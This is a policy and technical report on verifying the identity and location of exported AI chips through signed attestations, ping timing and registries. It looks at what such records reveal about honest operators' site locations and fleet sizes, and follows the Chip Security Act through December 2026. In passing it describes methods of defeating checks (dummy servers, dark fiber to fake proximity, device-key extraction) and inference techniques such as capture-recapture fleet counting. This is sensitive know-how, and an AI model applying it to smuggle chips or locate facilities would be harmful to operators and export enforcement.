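# What chip location and identity attestations reveal about legitimate operators

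## How an AI chip proves its identity and location, and who asks it to

AI chips are processors built to do the large volumes of parallel arithmetic needed to train and run AI models. They are installed in data centers, often by the thousand. Since 2022 the United States has restricted exports of the most advanced ones, chiefly to keep them out of China. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces the restrictions, but chips still get through. C4ADS (2026), a nonprofit research group, mapped several active routes into China, including purchases by universities and transshipment through Southeast Asia. Moving a chip to a place or user that its export approval does not allow is usually called diversion.

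One response to chip smuggling is to collect evidence from the chips themselves. An advanced AI chip can prove over a network which individual chip it is, and the time its reply takes limits how far away it can be. Comparing these results with a list of where each chip should be will expose many smuggled chips. But finding the missing chips requires checking all of them, so most of the records describe operators (the companies and governments that run the data centers) who have done nothing wrong. How much the records reveal about these operators depends on what the chip sends back and who receives it.

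A criminal case from 2026 shows why enforcement agencies want this kind of evidence. The Justice Department indicted three men affiliated with the server maker Super Micro for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China. Epoch AI, a research group, values the Nvidia chips at issue at $2.5 billion. According to Avellar and Grunewald's *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026), the alleged scheme used non-working copies of servers, with manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers, to fool inspectors after the real equipment had left for China. One defendant allegedly posed as an assistant from a local law firm during the visit. A dummy server can carry a convincing serial number, but a cryptographic check requires a response from the processor itself, which a non-working server can't produce.

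### The device key and the signed reply

A device key is a secret cryptographic key built into one chip. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that a signature came from the secret key, but the public key alone is not enough to produce such a signature. The manufacturer vouches for the public key by issuing a certificate for it, which is backed by a chain of other certificates ending at the manufacturer's root certificate.

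When somebody (the verifier) wants proof of a chip's identity, the exchange runs as follows.

1. The verifier picks a fresh random number, *n*, and sends it to the chip as a challenge.
2. The chip gathers measurements of its own state, *m*. These are mostly hashes, short digital fingerprints, of its driver and firmware.
3. The chip signs *n* and *m* together with its device key and returns the signature, the measurements and its certificates.
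4. The verifier checks the signature against the public key, follows the certificates back to the manufacturer's root, and compares the hashes with those of approved firmware.

The random number stops anyone from replaying an old answer, since last week's reply contains last week's number. The exchange produces an attestation, a statement signed by the chip that gives its identity and, often, the state of its firmware. The signature matches one chip's certificate, so the verifier learns which chip answered even if it only needed to know that some genuine chip with current firmware had done so. *Location Verification for AI Chips*, a 2024 paper from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) that set out much of the design now under discussion, is therefore a little generous about identity when it describes remote attestation as a way for a device to prove such things to a distant party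 "without revealing more information than necessary".

Advanced chips already have this function, as the Heritage Foundation's *The AI Arms Race Has a Tracking Problem* observes, so none of this required new hardware for the export-control debate. Its everyday use is commercial. A tenant, a customer who rents computing time on an operator's chips, may want proof that a machine is genuine and untampered before sending it confidential data. Such checks often pass through other companies. According to Intel's documentation, its verification service examines the evidence from the central processor itself and forwards the evidence from the graphics chip to Nvidia's Remote Attestation Service. A tenant's check on an operator can therefore leave a trace with the chip maker.

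These attestations depend on the device key staying inside the chip. Tee and Happel warn in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that an adversary with physical access could potentially extract the key, and they propose recognizing chips by small physical differences instead. Their proof of concept re-identified chips with up to 100% accuracy, though only in small-scale tests. With this method, a thief could no longer use a stolen key to impersonate an operator's chip, but no one could revoke the chip's physical traits the way a manufacturer can revoke a key.

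### Adding a clock

An attestation shows which chip answered but not where it is. GPS is a poor way to find out. AI Frontiers' *Can “Location Verification” Stop AI Chip Smuggling?* explains that satellite signals often fail to get through data center walls, and IAPS put the cost of faking them at as little as about $200.

A ping check times the signed reply instead. A landmark server, which is a server at a known place, sends the challenge and starts a clock. Since no signal travels faster than light, a reply that arrives after time *t* has come from a chip no farther away than

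*d* = *c* × *t* / 2

where *c* is the speed of light, about 300 kilometers per millisecond. The division by two is there because the signal has to go out and come back. Suppose a chip's export approval names Malaysia, and a landmark server in Kuala Lumpur gets the signed reply in 6 milliseconds. The chip is then within 900 kilometers of Kuala Lumpur. Mainland China is roughly 2,000 kilometers away at its nearest point, and a reply from there would need more than 13 milliseconds even at the speed of light. With several landmark servers the verifier can draw several circles, and the chip must lie where they overlap, an area that may be as small as a metropolitan region or as large as a country.

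A smuggler can lengthen the delay but cannot shorten it. Placing a relay computer next to the landmark server does not help, because the relay has no device key and must wait for the real chip to sign. The weak point is the speed the verifier assumes. Ordinary internet traffic moves through glass fiber at about two thirds of the speed of light and takes detours, so assuming typical network speeds gives a much tighter circle. But if the smuggler has a faster line than the verifier assumed, the chip will look closer than it is. IAPS gives dark fiber, a private line free of ordinary congestion and routing, as the way to do this.

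A congested link or slow network device makes a chip look farther away than it is, never nearer, so a legitimate site with poor connectivity can fail a check it should pass. IAPS suggested watching for sudden changes in a chip's usual delay as a sign that someone has moved it, but conceded that a change in the data center's own connections would produce the same sign. Chips may also fail to reply for legitimate reasons. Avellar and Grunewald point out that ping checks offer little visibility while chips are in transit or in a warehouse, and some data centers stay off the internet on purpose. IAPS nonetheless counted chips that stop reporting among the suspicious cases, so even a missing reply is treated as information about the operator.

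### The registry and the three records

A ping result means little until someone compares it with the place where the chip is supposed to be. A chip registry makes that comparison possible. It is a database that ties each chip's identifier to an owner and an approved place. IAPS expected each entry to include a unique identifier such as a serial number, the name of the company that bought the chip, and the site or country of deployment. Mobile phone networks already use a similar system. Every phone transmits a unique number when it joins a network, and the network checks the number against a register of stolen handsets.

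The United States has only parts of a registry for AI chips. Exporters file shipment details electronically before goods leave the country, and these filings are open to BIS, the Census Bureau and Customs and Border Protection but not to the public. License applications add quantities and end users. According to Avellar and Grunewald, these sources capture cumulative shipments but provide little information about which chips are in a given building today. They name one exception, the Data Center Validated End User program for approved foreign data centers, which requires members to keep inventory logs and report twice a year.

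The table below shows the three records. The ping result row lists what the calculation needs, plus one item that internet traffic normally carries anyway. A working system could log more.

| Record | Fields it holds | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Attestation | Chip's certificates and the identity in them; random number from the challenge; hashes of driver and firmware; signature | The verifier (operator, tenant, auditor or agency); often also a checking service, such as Nvidia's |
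| Ping result | Chip's identity; landmark server's identity and place; times of challenge and reply; date; usually the network address that answered | The organization running the landmark servers; a reporting server that combines results; whoever must act on a failure |
| Registry entry | Chip's identifier; buyer or owner; approved site or country; in some designs the current end user | The keeper of the registry: BIS, a chip maker or a third party, depending on the design |

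### Disclosure, inference and linkage

A reader of these records can learn more than their fields state. In this report, a disclosure is a fact stated in a record, and an inference is a fact worked out from records. For example, a registry entry that gives a chip's approved site as a particular building in Johor discloses the building. In the Kuala Lumpur example, the 6 milliseconds is a disclosure, and the conclusion that the chip is outside China is an inference from it.

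Linkage means joining separate records that share an identifier. Suppose a ping log places chip 0417 near Oslo without naming its owner, and a repair invoice names the owner of chip 0417 without giving a location. Anyone who has both documents can link that owner to the Oslo area.

Device keys identify chips more reliably than stickers because they give each chip one lasting identity that is very hard to copy. That identity appears in every attestation and ping result the chip produces, which makes the records easy to link. Without it, the check would not work against smugglers. Most of the trouble for legitimate operators comes from this linkage, because individual records often reveal little.

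### Who should run the checks

Someone has to own the landmark servers, keep the list of expected locations, and notice when the servers' measurements don't match the list. Avellar and Grunewald consider three candidates for this role: BIS, the exporting company, and an independent auditor accredited by BIS. For location checks, the exporting company is often the chip maker.

BIS has the legal authority and already holds the license applications and export filings. But Avellar and Grunewald describe its budget as relatively small and its technology as outdated as of July 2026, and they doubt that the $450 million the administration has requested for fiscal year 2027 would be enough. A BIS system would also give an American agency a continuing record of foreign companies' equipment, and in some cases foreign governments'.

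The chip maker could start soonest. It issued the certificates, runs an attestation service, and knows its direct buyers, so it needs to add little more than the clock. But it also has an interest in the outcome, because finding out that a customer is a smuggler would lose it a sale and embarrass it. In December 2026, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that he had not believed Megaspeed, a company that press reports had tied to possible diversion, was sending chips to China, and that Nvidia was still looking into it (Huang 2026, *Statement of Jensen Huang*). He may well have been sincere, but a regulator would still prefer not to rely on a seller's opinion of its buyers.

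An accredited third party would not sell chips, and it could check several makers' products with one network of servers. But no such body exists, because BIS has no accreditation system for auditors. It would also hold records on the customers of every participating chip maker, which no single company has today.

The most detailed recommendation so far comes from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a policy research group at Georgetown University. CSET's *Tracking AI Chips* (September 2026) compared the available methods on verifiability, accuracy, security and repeatability, and found ping checks and physical inspections the most feasible. It found ping checks more robust than other geolocation methods, inventory software, and mail-in or video inspections. Ping checks also cost less than physical visits as the number of chips grows. CSET therefore favors a centralized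 ping system, with inspectors following up the leads it produces.

CSET recommends that a single entity be responsible for knowing each chip's intended location and for reporting when the chip is somewhere else, even after the chip has changed hands several times. This entity could be BIS, the chip designers or a trusted third party. CSET's concern is that owners could easily fail to comply if the duty passed from one to the next. To avoid conflicts of interest, it says the landmark and reporting servers should belong to a third party certified by BIS. Under this scheme, two parties might hold records on an operator, one with the list of intended locations and the other with the ping results.

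CSET instead advises regulators to let each responsible company choose its own method at first, and to consider a mandate after a period of testing. It is also less enthusiastic about location verification than some advocates, arguing that the shortcomings are significant and have had too little attention. IAPS guessed in 2024 that a simple software version would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain for several years, while CSET calls the cost "feasible but non-trivial".

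Neither paper is mainly about the burden on honest operators, and the ratings in this literature can mislead readers about it. Avellar and Grunewald rate each mechanism by the access it requires, labeling ping checks "Not Invasive" and on-site inspections "Invasive". These labels describe access accurately, since a ping check sends nobody into the building. But a ping system keeps producing dated records for each chip as long as it runs, while an inspection produces one report on one day. An operator worried about what others can infer from its records could reasonably prefer inspections.

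### What the rules require in December 2026

No US law yet requires AI chips to prove their location. The Chip Security Act would come closest. The original bill of May 2025, reproduced in AGORA's *Chip Security Act 2025* (2025), would have given the Commerce Department 180 days after enactment to require location verification on every covered chip before export. License holders would have had to promptly report credible information that a chip was in the wrong place, had the wrong user, or showed signs of tampering.

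The House Foreign Affairs Committee passed a longer version in March 2026. In June Huizenga (2026), in *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, offered a similar text as an addition to the House's annual defense bill, and that wording gives a good idea of the duties now under negotiation. Commerce would have a year to issue a final rule. From then on, any covered data center chip going to or moving within a foreign country would need a "chip security mechanism" that shows whether someone has diverted it to a destination of concern. The text accepts four kinds:

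- periodic on-site audits or inventories;
- periodic attestations by a US-headquartered company, or another that Commerce considers reliable, that all the chips are accounted for;
- ping checks through a trusted landmark server;
- any other mechanism that Commerce finds convincing enough.

(The bill's "attestations" are assurances from a company. Elsewhere in these pages the word means a chip's signed statement.)

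Supporters stress that the requirements are light. The CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, says that companies, not the government, would prove where the chips are, and that the audit option protects data centers with no internet connection. Both claims have some basis. The June text also bars Commerce from reading the section as an instruction to require kill switches, geofencing or hardware changes, and it does not cover chips inside the United States. But it would let Commerce verify the ownership and location of any exported chip "in a manner the Secretary determines appropriate" and record each one's location and current end user, which would in effect create a chip registry. The 2025 bill contained the same power, but only holders of export licenses or other authorizations would have had to supply the information. The June text extends that duty to anyone involved in a covered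 chip's design, manufacture, sale, physical security, oversight, distribution or export.

The bill lists four options, but an operator may not be free to choose the audit over the ping. The Heritage Foundation describes the bill as leaving the choice to companies. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, reads the committee's version as leaving it to Commerce, and the June wording supports that reading because it lets the department require different mechanisms for different regions and parties. Who chooses may matter more to a legitimate operator than anything else in the bill, because the four options leave very different records.

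The protection for those records has gaps. The June text extends the confidentiality provision of existing export law to the new section, and it directs Commerce to prioritize confidentiality and cybersecurity risks when designing later, enhanced mechanisms. For the initial mechanisms, it mainly calls for the department to consult on how to share information securely. It sets no limit on how long Commerce may keep the location record. The final rule could also require companies to notify BIS whenever a mechanism still can't confirm that a chip is where it should be after a reasonable time for repairs. Some of those notices would concern only a broken network link.

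For most of 2026 the industry disputed that the technical part would work. In March the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." In November Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said Nvidia's representatives had told him privately that the company could track its chips (Newsroom America, *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts*, 2026). Nvidia did not respond to requests to confirm his account.

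The bill's prospects improved quickly after that. House Speaker Mike Johnson spoke of a growing consensus on limiting chip exports to China (Reuters, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). On December 3 Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach the Chip Security Act and two other chip bills to the annual defense authorization bill. Faisal (2026), in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, describes Scott as the last lawmaker whose approval the package needed and says congressional leaders expected to release the text within days. Congress has passed a defense authorization bill every year for more than half a century, so enactment looks likely. As of December 5, 2026, the bill had not been enacted, and the final wording could still differ from the June version.

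Nvidia acted first, announcing on November 30, 2026 that it would require neoclouds outside the United States to use Fleet Intelligence, its monitoring service for data center chips. Neoclouds are cloud companies whose main business is renting out AI chips. Nvidia says the service lets customers verify the identity and location of their chips for BIS audits and already covers more than 100,000 chips. In the same announcement, Nvidia said it would apply new Commerce rules on remote access to chips worldwide.

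Nvidia first described Fleet Intelligence in milder terms, as an opt-in service that customers would install themselves, with an open-source agent, to monitor the health of their equipment. Converge Digest (2026) reported its free general release in May. The agent runs on the operator's servers, uses Nvidia's attestation software, and streams its readings to a service in Nvidia's cloud. The readings include telemetry (regular reports on things like power draw and utilization), so the service collects more than identity and location. According to Nvidia's developer blog, the service also groups machines by physical or cloud site so that a customer can view its whole fleet on one screen.

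Two months earlier, CSET had recommended that the chip maker not run the servers. The chip maker will now run them for non-US neoclouds, before Congress has passed a law or BIS has accredited anyone else to do it.

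## What the records show about where data centers are

A location check based on ping times can still put a precise location on file. The ping time alone gives only a rough region, but the reply also comes from a network address, and the registry entry used for comparison may hold a street address. Supporters of location verification cite the roughness of the timing to reassure operators. Tao Burga of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, told AI Frontiers that the check would reveal nothing about what customers do with a chip, "not even where exactly the chip is". He is right about the timing, but the other records may be more precise.

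### How far timing narrows the map

Light in glass fiber covers about 200 kilometers per millisecond. With that speed in place of the vacuum figure, the greatest possible distance for a round trip of *t* milliseconds becomes

*d* = 200 × *t* / 2 kilometers

At the speed of light in fiber, a reply in 1 millisecond puts the chip within 100 kilometers, and a reply in 5 milliseconds puts it within 500. The 6-millisecond reply to Kuala Lumpur, which gave 900 kilometers at the vacuum speed, gives 600. A verifier worried about cheating may keep the larger circle, since a radio link is faster than fiber, but the smaller circle is the correct one for an honest operator.

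Someone who obtains the log can narrow down the location of an honest company's chips further. The company had no reason to fake its delays, so the reader can assume ordinary network speeds, including detours, and draw a smaller circle. The same log may therefore give a more precise location for a compliant operator than for a smuggler.

Extra landmark servers shrink the region where the chip could be. Suppose two of them stand 150 kilometers apart on an east-west line, and each gets the chip's reply in 1 millisecond. Each reply time alone places the chip within a circle of about 31,000 square kilometers, roughly the area of Belgium. The chip must lie inside both circles, and they overlap in a lens 50 kilometers wide and about 130 long, which covers about 4,500 square kilometers. A third landmark server to the north or south would probably cut off one end of the lens.

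Tests on real hardware show how much the results depend on where the landmarks are. In *Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation*, Alpay and Alpay (2026) rented chips from cloud providers and checked whether the machines were where the providers claimed. Their landmarks were public measurement points with published coordinates, including RIPE Atlas, a worldwide network of small devices that time internet connections. They then tested the stated site and 11 decoy locations against the circles.

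| Rented machine | Landmarks used | Radius of the tightest circle | What the timing established |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip in Sofia, Bulgaria | 30 | 3,168 km | Ruled out 9 of 11 decoys; Reykjavik remained possible |
| Nvidia V100 | 167 | 298 km | Within 270 km of the stated site; ruled out all 11 decoys |
| Nvidia B200 | 168 | 79 km | Within 44 km of the stated site; ruled out all 11 decoys |

The B200 result came from a nearby probe that got its reply in 0.79 milliseconds. Another probe also reported a sub-millisecond reply, which was physically impossible from its registered location. Someone had evidently registered it in the wrong place, and the pair discarded it. A verifier who relied on that probe alone would have placed an honest provider's chip near the probe's registered location, far from the real site.

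None of these location runs needed a signature from the chip. The B200 machine ignored ordinary pings, so the pair timed connections to an open port instead. The signature in a ping check is meant to stop another machine from answering in the chip's place. An honest operator doesn't make such substitutions, so anyone who knows the network address of one of its reachable machines can already make much the same measurement. An official check also links that location to a particular chip's identity.

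Published estimates of location accuracy vary widely. IAPS gives roughly 10 to 1,000 kilometers, depending on the algorithm and other conditions. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), a proposal for tamper-resistant chip hardware, puts the expected precision at typically only country-level, and a chip could reduce it further by responding late. Two groups that back the Chip Security Act give tighter figures. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Chip Security Act* gives a median accuracy of about 60 miles (97 kilometers), and the CAIS Action Fund gives about 50 miles (80 kilometers). These figures suit the groups' case because they are small enough to catch smugglers and large enough to reassure operators, but they are also plausible, since they fall between the B200 and V100 results.

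Every millisecond the chip spends on anything other than sending the reply adds 100 kilometers to the radius of the circle. If signing takes half a millisecond, a chip next door to the landmark server will look as if it could be 50 kilometers away. *AI Compute Governance*, a forum post on verifying chip locations, says signing probably takes under a millisecond, or at least a constant amount of time, and proposes measuring the network delay separately with ordinary pings. A verifier who knows the signing time can subtract it, which removes most of the added distance.

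In a real system, the circles would shrink over time. Congestion slows some replies and not others, so a verifier keeps the fastest reply time on record, which can only fall. The log will usually hold a smaller circle after a year than after a week. Avellar and Grunewald also recommend dense networks of landmark servers near jurisdictions with a high risk of diversion. These would locate an honest company in Malaysia more precisely than an equally honest one in a low-risk country.

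### The network address and the street address

Every reply sent over the internet carries a return address. Network operators register these addresses in blocks, and public databases connect the blocks to companies and, with varying reliability, to cities. In the Sofia run, timing alone narrowed the location only to a circle of more than 3,000 kilometers, which reached as far as Iceland. Alpay and Alpay then found that the address belonged to Vivacom, a Bulgarian telecom company, and that the connection entered the network of the internet company Cloudflare in Sofia. Together, these records pointed to that one city.

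Address data also has errors, as the misplaced probe illustrates, and a company can send its traffic out through a gateway in another city. But an honest operator would need a reason to do so, and the extra distance would lengthen its ping times and might make it fail the check.

According to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence uses server telemetry and reply times to assess whether chips are where they should be. It also groups machines by site, so Nvidia can see which of a neocloud's machines are together even if the timing is imprecise.

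The registry could be more revealing than either. IAPS left room for each entry to name either a site or a country. If entries name only countries, the registry adds almost nothing to what the export license already states. A registry of sites would list street addresses for every operator that uses controlled chips abroad. Avellar and Grunewald lean toward registering sites because it makes timing tricks harder. It is harder for a smuggler to fake a delay consistent with one building than a delay consistent with a whole country, such as Malaysia.

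Inspections reveal far more about location than a ping system does, though they may leave fewer dated records. Under the procedure Avellar and Grunewald describe, the company uploads an inventory with serial numbers, a facility layout or rack map, the shipping and receiving logs, and the names of the staff who will guide the visit. Inspectors then take timestamped, geotagged photographs of the equipment and file them in an online BIS database under the facility's compliance record. The video alternatives are nearly as intrusive, since staff film the outside of the building, the server rooms and the rack labels, preferably with cameras that embed their coordinates in the footage.

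At least one company in the supply chain usually knows a data center's street address. Chips often pass from the designer to a server builder, a distributor and a reseller before they reach the customer, and air waybills, carrier tracking data and warehouse receipts record the journey. These records are now spread across many unconnected companies, each of which sees only its own shipments. A registry would put the same information in one place and keep it up to date.

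### What anyone can already find

The addresses of the largest sites are already public, so a leak would reveal little. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the group builds its public database of AI data centers from news reports, satellite images, permits and company statements. Cooling equipment around the building or on the roof, a row of backup generators and a nearby electrical substation together distinguish a modern AI data center from a warehouse. In the United States, backup diesel generators normally need an air quality permit, and the application often gives the address, the owner, the number of buildings and even blueprints. Many local governments put these documents online.

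One of Epoch AI's searches started from about as much information as a good ping check would give. The group had read that Amazon had data centers in Madison County, Mississippi, which covers about 1,900 square kilometers, nearly the area of a circle 25 kilometers in radius. It scanned satellite images of the county, noticed a large area of freshly cleared land, and found buildings there that matched an Amazon data center it had already identified in Indiana. A region of that size does not hide a large campus from someone willing to search satellite images.

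This suggests that even rough timing can do harm, but the searchers in Mississippi got their hint from the press, and most big campuses leave many such hints. An outsider would learn something new from the timing record only where a large site exists and nobody has reported on it, most likely in a country where permits are not public. Epoch AI acknowledges that permit publishing varies widely around the world, and its database consists mostly of American sites. It estimates that the database covers 46% of the world's AI computing capacity as of December 3, 2026, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. So about half of the world's capacity is missing from the best free source, though some of it will be known locally or to people who pay for data. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* describes one paid source, a data center model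 that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells to companies for forecasting and business intelligence.

Much of the missing half is probably in small data centers. Epoch AI warns that it can easily overlook data centers under 100 megawatts and that these could add up to a significant amount of computing. Many smaller operators rent a hall in a shared data center, where the landlord supplies power and cooling. A satellite photograph will show the landlord's generators, but not which tenants own AI chips or whether any of them do. Even for sites it has analyzed thoroughly, Epoch AI sometimes cannot tell who uses them, because the rental arrangements are often secret.

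Timing reveals little about a company whose chips are in a shared building. Suppose a ping check puts a neocloud's chips within 40 kilometers of the center of a big city. That circle may contain dozens of data centers, and timing can't distinguish them. Cloud companies commonly announce the city or region anyway, because customers care about delay and which country's law applies to their data. Even 10 kilometers, the best case in IAPS's range, is about the distance within which Epoch AI treats neighboring buildings as a single site.

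A registry entry with a street address would identify the building, which neither the clock nor the satellite can do. If the entry also gave the floor or cage number, as a rack map would, it would identify the room. Such a precise record therefore reveals much more about a small operator abroad than about Microsoft or Meta, whose campuses already appear in satellite photographs. Neoclouds often rent space by the floor or cage, and Nvidia now requires the non-US ones to use its monitoring service.

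### Why operators keep quiet about sites

Some reasons for keeping a data center's location secret no longer apply by the time its chips can reveal it. A company buying several parcels for a campus will pay more if the sellers learn who is buying, and residents who dislike the project can organize earlier if they hear of it earlier. Both concerns fade once construction starts, since free satellite images will show the cleared land. A chip can respond to landmark servers only after someone has installed it and connected it to a network, long after the land deal is finished.

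Export paperwork arrives sooner, since a license application or registry entry may name the destination before the chips ship. For a new building, that could be during construction. The operator already has the land for that building by then, but if it hopes to buy adjacent land, it has some reason to care who reads the application, particularly if the application mentions later deliveries.

Burglary is a concern for as long as the site runs. The servers and network equipment for a gigawatt of computing capacity cost about $26 billion, according to Epoch AI's cost model, so even a rented 10-megawatt hall holds around $260 million of hardware. Chips are small for their price, and export controls have created buyers who do not ask for paperwork. AI Frontiers cites a New York Times report on a market vendor in Shenzhen who was arranging a shipment worth more than $100 million.

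A location circle 40 kilometers wide would be little help to a burglar, but the inspection file would be useful because it gives the address, a rack map and a list of what is in each rack. An operator that has been robbed, however, would want its chips to be traceable. IAPS lists finding stolen chips among the uses of location verification, provided that someone switches the chips on. A company could reasonably want the ping check and still object to the file.

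Keeping rivals from learning a site's location is the least convincing reason to hide it, at least for a large site. Rivals can read Epoch AI's database for free and buy a fuller model from SemiAnalysis. The market for such a model suggests that knowing where and when competitors build is worth money, and that a fair amount of this information is already for sale. A competitor would learn more from a record of which chips are in the building and who rents them.

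### The strikes on Amazon's Gulf data centers

Physical attack was a mostly theoretical worry for commercial data centers until 2026. Early on March 1, after US and Israeli strikes on Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates that belonged to Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division. A third, in Bahrain, was damaged shortly afterward. *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*, a news summary, describes this as possibly the first time anyone has targeted such facilities in a war.

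Amazon's status page reported that two UAE facilities "were directly struck", while in Bahrain a drone hit close to one of its facilities and caused "physical impacts to our infrastructure", according to Tom's Hardware's *Drones attack several AWS Middle East region data centers amid Iran war*. The strikes damaged buildings and cut power. They impaired two of the three sites that make up Amazon's UAE cloud region, and the company urged customers to move critical work elsewhere, according to Fox Business' *Amazon data centers damaged by drone strikes in the Middle East*. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reported that roughly 60 Amazon services were disrupted. Banks, payment systems, ride-sharing companies and food delivery apps were among those affected.

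Iranian state media said Iran targeted Amazon's Bahrain data center because of the company's support for the US military (Torre News, *Amazon's Bahrain data center targeted by Iran for support of U.S. military*, 2026). Amazon describes only a near miss there, so the drone may have missed its target, or it may have been meant for something else and the explanation came later. The UAE strikes are harder to attribute to chance because they directly hit two separate buildings of one company. Iran also threatened other data centers in the region.

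If the attackers had held a ping log with a radius of 20 miles (32 kilometers), tighter than the figures from either campaign group, they would have learned almost nothing from it about Bahrain. The main island is about 50 kilometers long and under 20 wide, so a circle that size could cover all of it, and Amazon already advertises a Bahrain region by name. In the UAE, the circle would have covered about 3,200 square kilometers, around 4% of the country. That would have narrowed the search to one city and its surroundings, but a drone needs the coordinates of a particular building.

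A government with access to commercial satellite images could then search the circle for a data center and compare the candidates with known Amazon buildings, as Epoch AI did in Mississippi. Amazon's standard design has no obvious cooling fans outside, which makes its capacity hard to estimate, but Epoch AI still recognized the buildings. A ping log would have saved such a searcher some time but was not necessary, because Iran found two of the three UAE sites before any general duty to report chip locations existed.

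Kahn (2026), in *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, points out that the cloud runs on buildings and "that address can be hit by a drone". Amazon is large and conspicuous, and its address was evidently available. A neocloud with one hall in a shared building is harder to find, so a registry would be a real help to an attacker. It would also show which of several similar buildings held AI chips, so an attacker with a limited number of drones could send them to the right ones.

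The records would matter more once an attack had begun. A public status page reports problems by region, while a ping log would show which chips had stopped responding and when they came back, and so whether a strike had worked. If the operator moved its surviving chips to another building, it would have to report the new site or fail its next check, and for a while the registry might be the only record of that site outside the company.

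## What the records show about cluster size and growth

Anyone with a complete set of location records can work out the size of each site by counting. Every attestation and every ping result carries the identity of one chip, so the number of different identities in the responses from a building is the number of working chips there. This works even if the records don't include the size of the cluster, the group of networked chips that can work together on one job.

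### Counting identities

Suppose the chips at one site answer a check every day, and the log for a week holds 52,500 results. Removing the repeats leaves 7,500 identities, which is the number of chips at the site. The record holder can then look up when each identity first appeared and add up these first appearances to get a growth curve, which shows how many chips the operator had running by any given date. Daily checks show the day each chip arrived, while an annual audit would show only the year.

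Some first appearances are not growth. Operators replace failed chips, and each replacement brings a new identity. This effect is small. Avellar and Grunewald cite a study of 1,056 Nvidia chips at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications, where about 0.45% needed replacing each year. At that rate, a fleet of 10,000 would produce 45 misleading first appearances a year, and the record holder could correct for them by subtracting the identities that had stopped answering. A chip that moves between two of an operator's buildings also looks new at its second address, and anyone without the first building's records will mistake the move for an expansion.

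These totals can help regulators detect smuggling. If an operator received 10,000 chips and only 7,500 respond, smugglers may have the other 2,500, though those chips may also be in crates until the site has power. Avellar and Grunewald note that an inspector with only a rough idea of how many chips to expect can still tell that something is wrong if the building could not hold that many.

A mechanism that checks very few chips may still require a count of all of them. Avellar and Grunewald propose random return requests, in which BIS picks a few serial numbers at random and gives the owner perhaps 24 to 48 hours to ship those chips to a nearby US embassy or consulate for a short time. BIS needs a list to sample from, so the proposal begins with a central registry of serial numbers and owners. BIS would therefore know the size of the owner's fleet before it requested any chips. The single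 responsible entity that CSET recommends could also count every operator's fleet from its list.

### Estimating a fleet from a small part of it

An outsider can estimate the number of chips in a cluster without a full list of them by using a method called capture-recapture. Biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them, put them back, and see how many marked fish turn up in the next catch. For chips, the device key serves as the mark.

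Imagine a company that rents machines from a neocloud for a few hours in each of two weeks and asks every chip it gets for an attestation. It sees 400 chips in the first week and 500 in the second, and 20 of them appear in both weeks. Those 20 are 4% of the second week's chips. If the second week's chips are typical of the fleet, the 400 chips from the first week must be about 4% of the whole fleet. So the estimate is

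*N* = *a* × *b* / *m* = 400 × 500 / 20 = 10,000 chips

where *a* and *b* are the numbers seen in each week and *m* is the number seen in both. The company has seen only 880 different chips, less than 9% of the fleet.

The estimate is rough because the overlap is small. Chance alone could easily have made the overlap 13 chips or 30, and a 95% interval for the size of the fleet runs from roughly 6,500 to 16,000. Larger samples narrow the interval quickly. With 2,000 chips in the first week, 2,500 in the second and 500 in both, the estimate is still 10,000, but the interval shrinks to about 9,400 to 10,700.

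The calculation depends on a few assumptions, including that the fleet stays the same between the two weeks. If the operator only adds chips, the calculation still gives the size of the fleet in the second week. An outsider who repeats it every month therefore gets a rough growth curve.

The assumption that every chip is equally likely to turn up each time is more doubtful. Cloud software may tend to give a returning customer the same machines. If that pushed the overlap from 20 chips to 100, the estimate would fall to 2,000, a fifth of the true figure. Chips reserved for one large customer will never turn up, so the estimate covers only chips that are for rent.

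The method also requires the outsider to recognize a chip it has seen before. If identifiers changed with every check, the overlap would be zero and the formula would give no estimate, so the outsider would know only that the fleet had at least 500 chips. If identifiers changed for just half of the chips between the two weeks, the overlap would drop to about 10 and the estimate would double to 20,000, which would mislead anyone who trusted it more than having no estimate. Changing identifiers does less to hide the total from someone who sees every reply, because when each chip answers once per round, that person can count the replies without identifying the chips.

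### The serial numbers in Amazon's cloud

Identifiers have revealed details of a cloud company's business before. Amazon's Elastic Compute Cloud (EC2) rents out virtual servers, called instances, and it gave each one a cryptic ID. In September 2009 a technologist named Guy Rosen worked out what the IDs contained. *Estimating the size of Amazon Web Services using instances* (2010) reproduces his account from a year later, in which he explains that each ID encoded a serial number that rose by a regular amount with each new resource. By comparing readings taken at different times, Rosen could estimate how many resources had been created in between.

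*Amazon EC2 Adding 50,000 Instances A Day* (ITPro Today, 2009) reported Rosen's count of more than 50,000 launches in 24 hours in one region, and 8.4 million since the service began. Amazon released little detail on the growth of its cloud business at the time. The trade publication CIO calculated that Rosen's daily rate came to more than 18 million launches a year, and reported that he admitted he might have misunderstood the IDs.

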